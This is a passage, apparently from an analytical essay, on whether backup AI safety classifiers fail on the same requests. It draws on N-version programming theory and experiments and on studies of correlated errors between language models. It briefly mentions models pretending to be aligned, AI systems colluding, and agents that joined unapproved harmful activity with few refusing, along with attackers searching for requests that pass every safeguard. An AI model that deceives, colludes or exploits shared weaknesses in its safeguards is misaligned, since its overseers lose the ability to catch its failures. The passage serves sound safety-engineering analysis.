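Most of the additional false alarms come from switching to an unrelated model as the backup, which stops 475 more harmful requests but blocks 3,984 more harmless ones. Switching from that model to one with antimonotonic errors stops the last 25 harmful requests and blocks only 16 more harmless ones. Those 16 are a weak objection to the complementary model for a company that has already accepted the false alarms of an independent backup. If each classifier missed 0.4% of harmful requests and blocked 5% of harmless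 ones, the second switch would look much worse, because it would stop fewer than one additional harmful request and block 2,500 additional harmless ones.

The best pair of classifiers would have antimonotonic misses and comonotonic false alarms. This is logically possible because misses and false alarms occur on different requests. Deployers may not be able to find such pairs, though, because a model that works differently enough to catch other attacks may well flag other harmless requests too. Testing only on attacks would not reveal these additional false alarms.

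A company can also reduce false alarms by adding a third classifier and blocking a request only when two agree. If all errors are independent, with the same error rates of 5% and 0.4%, the choice of rule has these effects on the same stream:

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier decides | 500 | 4,000 |
| Either of two can block | 25 | 7,984 |
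| Any of three can block | about 1 | 11,952 |
| Two of three must agree | about 73 | 48 |

Requiring two of three classifiers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but allows 48 more misses than the pair does. If no two classifiers ever erred on the same request, this rule would eliminate both kinds of error. But those figures describe average harmful requests. If skilled attackers could find requests that each classifier missed 60% of the time, and exactly two classifiers failed on 90% of them, that 90% would get past the vote, whereas none would get through if any one classifier could block a request.

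## Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

According to premise 3, deployers can find backups that rarely fail on the cases that defeat the main system. One way to get such a backup is to have a different team build it without talking to the first. Long before companies had AI classifiers, software engineers did this with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Airbus has used separately written programs in its flight controls.

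In experiments, programs written independently failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as engineers had hoped they would be. The theory that explains why also describes what it would take for two systems to fail together less often than independence would predict.

### When two teams use the same method

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of a case x is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Later authors write this proportion as θ(x) and call θ the difficulty function.

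Suppose two teams use the same development process and have no contact, so that each team's program is a separate random draw from this population. On a particular case x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen case is the average of θ(x)² over all cases. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

probability of joint failure = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

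The first term is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if all cases are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so two programs developed in this way fail together, on average, at least that often.

If half of all cases have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other half 0.19, the mean difficulty is 0.10, and two programs that failed independently would both fail with probability 0.10², or 0.01. The actual probability is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 0.0181. The difference of 0.0081 is the variance in difficulty.

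Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same cases because some cases are harder for every team. Suppose half of all cases are hard, and two programs each fail on 19% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, independently within each class. Each program then fails on 10% of cases overall. If the first program fails, there is a 95% chance that the case is hard, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 10% to 18.1%, even though neither team copied the other's mistakes. Littlewood's example is software that flies an aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in good weather, whoever writes the program.

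Rare hard cases make the problem worse. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of cases correctly, and on the rest the chance that a program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails with probability 0.0058 and a pair fails together with probability 0.0037, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. Assuming independence would give a joint failure probability of about 0.00003, which is 110 times too low.

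In the company's example, the unrelated model shared one kind of miss with the present classifier, as expected by chance. Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests the two would probably share more kinds of miss if their makers used much the same methods.

### When the methods differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each team to use a different method, such as another programming language or another way of testing. Engineers call this forced diversity when a manager requires it. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

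probability of joint failure = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the table, the first system's difficulties are 0.01 and 0.19 throughout, and every second method has the same mean difficulty of 0.10:

| Method used for the second system | Difficulty of class 1 | Difficulty of class 2 | Joint failure |
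|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.0181 |
| Somewhat different | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0145 |
| Equally good on both classes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Reverse of the first | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.0019 |

Two methods could both produce faulty systems without those systems ever failing on the same case. This happens only if, for every case, at least one of the methods never produces a system that fails on it.

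The reversed method has another advantage if attackers choose the cases. With two systems built by the same method, an attacker who sends only class 2 requests raises the probability of joint failure from 0.0181 to 0.0361. With the reversed method, the probability is 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.0019, in both classes, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the mix of requests.

Using two methods does not guarantee a negative covariance, as the second row of the table shows. Littlewood and Miller proved a weaker guarantee. If two systems built by method A would fail together as often, on average, as two built by method B, then a pair with one system from each method will fail together no more often than that on average. Because the square of θA(x) − θB(x) cannot be negative, θA(x) × θB(x) is never more than the average of θA(x)² and θB(x)². Averaging over all cases gives the result.

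The guarantee depends on the two methods being about equally good. If the second method had difficulties of 0.19 and 0.37, the mixed pair would have a 0.0361 probability of failing together, twice that of two systems built by the first method.

### What happened when 27 programmers wrote the same program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had been through several million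 tests.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

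Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one university's teaching.

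Using several programs still helped a great deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculate from Knight and Leveson's data that a single program failed with an average probability of 0.000698 and a majority vote among three with an average probability of 0.0000367, about 19 times less often. The gain from a backup was larger. The same data imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than one case in a million.

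Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs came from a casual process and that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They add that a NASA project with 20 programs used a process close to the one the critics recommended, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which programs written by AI coding agents also failed together far more often than chance would predict.

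### Whether anyone has observed negative dependence

*Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) reports that the only pairs of Knight and Leveson's programs with negatively correlated failures were pairs that never failed together. It describes a similar result for thousands of programs submitted to an online programming contest, where even pairs written in different languages tended to fail together. For one contest problem, however, the correlation shrank greatly when researchers removed the less reliable programs.

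This is weaker evidence against negative dependence than it looks. For two finished programs, Salako writes the covariance of their failures as:

P(both fail) × P(both work) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

When programs are reliable, the product subtracted in the covariance formula (one program's rate of failing alone times the other's) is tiny. If each of two programs fails alone on 500 cases in a million, this product is 0.00000025, so a single joint failure in a million cases is enough to make the covariance positive. Only pairs with no joint failures could show a negative correlation. But independent programs with these failure rates would usually have no joint failures in a million cases either, so the tests could not distinguish negative dependence from independence. Negative dependence should be easier to detect in AI safeguards on cases where they fail often, such as skilled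 attacks.

The contest results also show that using a different method, such as another programming language, may have little effect on which cases are hard. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (2012), Popov, Stankovic and Strigini used a large population of programs to test several required differences, alone and in combination. Some combinations reduced joint failures much more than leaving the differences to chance. But the gains varied widely between programming problems, and requiring more differences did not always increase them.

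A different maker or type of model is therefore a reason for the company to test a candidate backup, but a poor substitute for the test. A difference is more promising if it plausibly changes which requests are hard. For example, the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' tests used information that the external classifiers lacked.

### Creating negative dependence on purpose

The theory so far assumes that the teams have no contact, but real teams share deadlines, corrections to the specification, and sometimes test cases. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) add these shared influences to the theory. For each case, the influences create a covariance between the two teams' chances of failing on it. The average of this covariance over all cases becomes a third term in the probability of joint failure.

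This term is often positive. For example, a shortened deadline probably makes both programs worse on every case. If a manager could draw each team's deadline independently from the same distribution, each program would be just as reliable on average, but the two would fail together less often. Sharing one randomly chosen set of test cases also makes joint failures more likely, because both teams will overlook the faults those tests miss.

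A manager can also make the third term negative. Salako and Strigini suggest letting the teams choose their own algorithms but requiring the choices to differ. Suppose two algorithms are available, and on some case one always fails and the other always works. If each team chooses by tossing its own coin, both fail on that case with probability 1/4. If the second team must use the algorithm the first team didn't choose, each team still has a 1/2 chance of failing, but they never fail together. The teams can't be completely isolated under this arrangement, because the second team's choice depends on the first team's.

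Salako and Strigini conclude that managers should consider adjusting one team's process during the work to make it as different as possible from the other's, instead of only setting differences at the start. An AI company could do something similar by training the backup on requests that the current classifier misses. That would reduce joint failures on the kinds of miss the company had already found, but the backup might still share kinds that nobody had found yet.

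Negative dependence is therefore possible in principle, and developers can aim for it, but the theory does not show how often they succeed. The theory relies on difficulty functions, which are usually impossible to estimate because that would require building many systems by the same method. Salako and Strigini rank some ways of organising the work but do not quantify the benefit.

### The average pair and the deployed pair

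The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller give averages over all the pairs that the teams might have built. A company deploys one pair, which can be much better or much worse than the average. Knight and Leveson's failure counts show how large the difference can be. Their version 7 failed on 71 of the million cases, and these are three of its possible backups:

| Backup for version 7 | Cases on which the backup fails | Cases on which both fail |
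|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 427 | 71 |
| Version 14 | 1,368 | 71 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 0 |

Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs, yet in these tests it handled every case on which version 7 failed. Version 12 failed far less often overall but was useless as a backup for version 7, because it failed on all of those cases. The programs all came from the same specification and procedure, so a company that knew only how the developers had worked could not have predicted which pair would do well. Littlewood and colleagues also note that some groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

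A low average can also hide a small chance of a very bad pair. In the two-class example, systems built by opposite methods fail together with an average probability of 0.0019. If each system's failures are scattered thinly across both classes, nearly every pair is close to that figure. The average is the same if each system either handles a whole class correctly or fails on all of it, but then more than 99% of pairs never fail together, and about one pair in 260 fails together on half of all cases.

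Salako and Strigini therefore limit what they claim from their results. Evidence about the development process helps a manager decide how to build a pair of systems and later helps show that the approach was reasonable, but it does not establish how often the finished pair fails together. To learn that, the company has to test the pair itself, which is hard when joint failures are very rare.

### What a second system costs

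A second system takes money and time that could have improved the first. In the two-class example, adding a system built by the same method reduces the probability of failure from 0.10 to 0.0181. To do as well with a single system, the company would have to eliminate 82% of that system's failures. Whether that is cheaper than adding a second system depends on how good the first already is. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause the most failures, so each further improvement usually takes more work and prevents fewer failures.

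The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs would generally be a better investment than one excellent program, and increasingly so as the required reliability rose. Littlewood and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the advantage of voting grows as the individual programs improve. In Knight and Leveson's data, removing the four least reliable programs cut the advantage of a three-program vote from a factor of 19 to 7, but removing more of them eventually raised it to 92. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of only about 2 under the conditions where single programs were most reliable, compared with 64 where they failed much more often. A company whose present classifier is already very good may therefore gain less from a backup than it would expect from the averages in these experiments.

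Few experiments have directly compared N-version programming with spending the same effort on alternatives such as better testing. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson could name only one, a university experiment. A defender of diversity can still point out that development is unpredictable. Littlewood and colleagues compare a second version to insurance against the first turning out unusually unreliable, which a company may not discover until after deploying the system.

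Keeping the teams apart can also make each system less reliable. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between software engineers and systems engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking. Salako and Strigini respond that a company can build more than one version without completely isolating the teams. Suppose two isolated teams would each produce a system that fails with probability 0.10, and that when one fails, the other fails 20% of the time. The probability of joint failure is then 0.02. If the teams discussed the specification, they might halve their individual failure rates but also adopt some of the same misunderstandings, raising the 20% to 30%. The systems' failures would be more closely related, but the probability of joint failure would fall to 0.015.

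## How often current AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have begun to test AI models much as Knight and Leveson tested student programs, by giving many models the same tasks and counting how often they fail on the same ones. In nearly all of these tests, models failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But some pairs had much less overlap in their failures than others, and a company could use that information to choose a backup.

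### Giving the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

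When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

Using models from different companies avoids only some of this overlap. On Helm, with accuracy held fixed, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy.

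These figures do not show how often both models fail. One pair of models could both err on 1% of questions and another pair on 20%, and each pair could still give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The measure is also uninformative about classifiers that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless", because two classifiers that both miss a harmful request always give the same wrong answer.

Shared errors matter more when models vote or grade each other's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, which helps explain why the majority vote did worse than the best single model. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

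Their hiring simulation comes closer to measuring joint failure. Each simulated firm used an AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected was much less likely to get a different result at another firm than one would expect with 20 firms.

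### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity score that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability, over all questions, that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

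Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and are certain of every answer. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or about 0.813. If both err on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, they agree on 88% of questions and score about 0.36. If they never err on the same question, each is a perfect backup for the other, yet they agree on 80% and score about −0.07, only slightly below zero. Ordinary correlation is also close to zero for perfect backups when failures are rare.

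Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had more similar errors on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty does not seem to account for the trend. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of it. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

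### How often every model fails

A company with several backups most needs to know how often all its systems fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. Of 330 mathematics problems, the best model failed 16.4%. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those.

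Chen also tried to predict this figure from how strongly each pair of AI models' errors were correlated. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairs predicted that the AI models would all fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual rate. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the actual rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, is still above the prediction. A company that checks its safeguards only two at a time could therefore underestimate how often they all fail together.

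Multiple-choice tests can hide cases where every model would otherwise fail, because at least one model is likely to guess right. Chen tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level science questions with answer options, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same benchmark, all the models failed the same 10. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million.

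The overlap can also be expressed as an equivalent number of independent models. If every pair among k models has correlation c, averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging the answers of k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

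Errors in estimating quantities overlap even more. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. These correlations reflect the size and direction of errors, so they are not directly comparable with correlations between safeguards that either work or fail.

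### Programs written by AI models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked twelve models to write programs for 224 contest-style problems, using five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic checks and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. They counted a program, or a group of programs deciding by majority vote, as correct only if it passed every test for that problem.

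| Arrangement | Reliability | Share of the gain expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Single program | 0.88 | – |
| Vote among three | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Vote among five | 0.91 | 0.44 |

If the programs had failed independently, the five-program vote would have risen to about 0.95. Groups of five programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 with GPT-4.1-mini.

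Programs that fail different tests can still share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, yet most shared the same fault. They relied on overall features of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignored where the values were. Two such programs might look complementary on one set of tests but fail together on another.

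In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI agents that can write and revise programs with little supervision. They tried to generate 69 programs from the original missile-launch specification and admitted 48 to the experiment. Of these, 27 never failed on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

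Among the 21 fallible programs, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same cases, and many of these pairs combined programs written in different languages and with different coding tools. A single geometric mistake caused most of the failures. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

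Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But one very poor program failed on 10,469 cases and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the gain from voting was therefore protection against getting that one program, which supports Littlewood and colleagues' comparison of a second version to insurance.

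### Selecting models that fail differently

Before testing every pair of models, a company could use their makers as an obvious first guide to which ones share the fewest errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how well this works with 15 models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. Two models failed jointly when both accepted the same false claim. This task resembles screening more closely than multiple-choice questions do, because each model gives a yes-or-no verdict.

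Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts with two types of probe trained on the models' internal activations:

| Type of probe | Pair of models | Average correlation of errors | Joint failure on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| First type | different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Second type | same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Second type | different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

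Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation both times but barely changed the rate of joint failure. About half of the joint failures would have occurred even if the models had erred independently at the same rates. The rate of joint failure varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company might find a much better backup by testing several pairs than by choosing a model based on its maker.

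Probes reduced joint failures compared with the models' own answers, from 13.3% to 9.1% with the first type of probe. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' encouraging result, because they paired a probe with an external classifier, whereas Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with probes.

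They also devised a check that finds some shared errors without an answer key. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since these look like correct answers.

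Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of shared errors in the way models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined end to end, the distance between x and y is:

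[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each response compresses to 500 bytes and the two together compress to 700, the distance is 0.4. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to about 1,000 bytes together, for a distance of about 1. The distance also depends on the responses' length and choice of characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the contents of each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions did not predict. This remaining part reflects differences in how the models order and structure their text.

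Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average partial rank correlation was −0.216, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses. This correlation is between diversity and shared errors, so it does not mean that the models' failures were negatively correlated. The relationship is also weak, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four, and the average shrank to about −0.11 with the strongest measure of meaning.

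Tieman and Markou then considered all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for groups of similar accuracy. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. Answering fewer questions could still help a company that sends unanswered cases to a human reviewer, though the reviewer would have more to do.

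The benefit for backups was smaller than the benefit for voting. In the diverse groups, all five models were wrong on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100. A vote improves if the models that are wrong choose different wrong answers, but a backup helps only if at least one model is right.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models and found that a majority vote was, on average, 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark. Weaker models often outvoted the strongest one. Among models of similar accuracy, however, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

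### Whether any pair had negatively dependent failures

Premise 3 requires pairs of systems that fail together less often than independent ones would. The least dependent pairs in these studies are the best place to look for them:

| Study | What it compared | Least dependent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 36 pairs of judges | lowest correlation 0.161 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | pairs of coding models | lowest average overlap score 0.80, where 0 is independence |
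| Gorbett and colleagues | 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset | correlation zero or negative in none or 11%, depending on the probe |
| Ron and colleagues | 210 pairs of fallible programs | correlation zero or negative in 56 |

GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least dependent pair of models that Nogueira and colleagues tested. Their programs still failed the same tests more often than expected by chance, but voting among five of their programs gave 0.69 of the gain expected if failures were independent, compared with an average of 0.44. No pair of models was complementary on average.

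Individual programs might have tended to fail on different cases, but the tests could hardly have shown it. The overlap score is the number of joint failures minus the number expected if the programs failed independently, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two programs each fail two of ten tests. If they fail the same two, the score is 3, which is strong evidence of positive dependence. If they fail entirely different tests, the score is only −0.75, which could easily occur by chance.

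Ron and colleagues' 56 pairs look more promising, and other figures in the experiment suggest that they never failed together. Of the 11,844 groups of three whose majority vote never failed, 10,296 contained at least two perfect programs, meaning programs that never failed themselves. The other 1,548 contained at most one. A group with one perfect program and two fallible ones always succeeds if the fallible two never fail together. Combining each of the 27 perfect programs with each of the 56 pairs gives 1,512 such groups, which would account for nearly all of the 1,548.

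However, most of the fallible programs failed on fewer than 1,000 cases in a million, so a lack of joint failures is weak evidence of negative dependence, as it was for Knight and Leveson's programs. The same caution applies to Gorbett and colleagues' 11%, because accurate probes make few errors that could coincide.

None of these studies establishes that any pair of AI systems has negatively dependent failures, but they do show that some pairs are much less positively dependent than others. This supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which deployers look for systems whose failures overlap relatively little. Choosing such systems provides much of the practical benefit of a backup. The studies tested models that developers had built for other purposes. None trained a backup specifically on the main system's misses, so the studies provide little evidence about how far deliberate effort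 could reduce the overlap.

### From benchmark errors to safety failures

Most of this evidence comes from questions that models often get wrong, whereas a good safeguard seldom fails. Two models might share many ordinary errors because they learned the same misconception, yet be vulnerable to unrelated attacks. They might also make different errors on ordinary questions but both be vulnerable to the same unusual trick. Attackers make the second possibility more serious because they can keep searching for requests that get past both safeguards, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed.

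In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the models' failures probably overlapped only slightly more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The average overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The extra tests alone would have raised the score to about 3.

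Safeguards can also share a weakness that benchmarks of separate models do not measure. Of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, three were trained classifiers, one used the protected model's own word probabilities, and three involved no learning. Only two of the trained classifiers, both probes, shared training data. Yet all seven safeguards protected the same model, whose safe behaviour depends heavily on the first few words of its response. An attack that changes those words might therefore affect several safeguards at once, even if their designs differ.

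A few findings bear more directly on safety failures. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes four groups of three models answering medical questions. In each group, all three models shared many of the high-risk errors, so a second opinion from within the group would not have caught them. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few agents refused. Those agents were probably much alike, so the incident is better evidence of the risk from near copies than from unrelated models.

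Benchmark results are good evidence against assuming that two safeguards fail independently. However, a company cannot use them to determine how often its own safeguards would fail together, or which of two candidate backups would better resist a skilled attacker.

### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

Researchers have few failures to count for techniques meant to keep very capable future systems safe. Dung and Mai instead reasoned about the conditions in which seven such techniques might fail. Three of them train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), from another AI system (RLAIF), or from a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activations. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification,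 a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can handle.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
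| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | all except Scientist AI |

In Dung and Mai's analysis, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses, and RLHF shares all of them except openness to collusion. Developers can add all three to existing models at little cost, but combining them may give less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only the last failure condition, so they are the closest match to the company's complementary model. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two, but they know of no highly capable general model that uses debate.

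The table is conceptual and contains no measured failure rates. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are open to dispute. For example, their discussion suggests that deception and collusion could also defeat iterated amplification, although their table marks it as safe from both.

The number of conditions under which two techniques both fail is also a poor guide to how likely they are to fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models will generalise dangerously from alignment training, and that debate and representation engineering would both fail if they did. The risk of both failing would then be at least 10%, even though they share only one weakness. Two techniques that share five weaknesses could be safer together if those conditions were unlikely, or if the techniques usually failed on different occasions when the conditions held. Most of the conditions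 also concern how AI development as a whole turns out, so a company cannot learn their probabilities by running more test requests through its safeguards.

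## Choosing safeguards when their joint failure rate is unknown

Premise 3 requires deployers to find AI systems with negatively dependent failures and to recognise them as such. Benchmark results cannot show whether the company's own two classifiers fail this way, so the obvious remedy is to test the pair.

### How many tests it takes

If two classifiers both miss a harmful request with probability r, the chance that n randomly chosen requests produce no joint miss is (1 − r)ⁿ. The company can rule out a joint rate of r at 95% confidence once this chance falls to 0.05, which takes about 3/r tests. Two classifiers that each miss 5% of requests would both miss 0.25% if their failures were independent. The company therefore needs about 1,200 tests without a joint miss to conclude that the pair does better than independence. The number rises steeply as the classifiers improve:

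| Miss rate of each classifier | Joint rate if independent | Tests needed with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 3 million |

A good pair can easily fail this test. If two classifiers each had a 5% miss rate but missed the same request half as often as independent classifiers would, they would have only a 22% chance of getting through 1,200 requests without a joint miss. After one joint miss, the company would need about 1,900 requests in total, with no further joint misses, to reach the same conclusion.

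The company could save some work by running the backup only on requests that the main classifier missed. If the backup caught 59 of these in a row, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them. But finding 59 misses by random sampling still takes about 1,200 requests. The company may already have misses from past incidents, but somebody noticed those, so they may be easier for a backup to catch than the rest.

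Tests are much more informative when failures are common. The skilled attackers in the earlier example get past each classifier 60% of the time, so about 60 of their attacks would usually be enough to show that both classifiers in an antimonotonic pair fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 46,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. They report that engineers completed testing of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

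Testing cannot practically confirm much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

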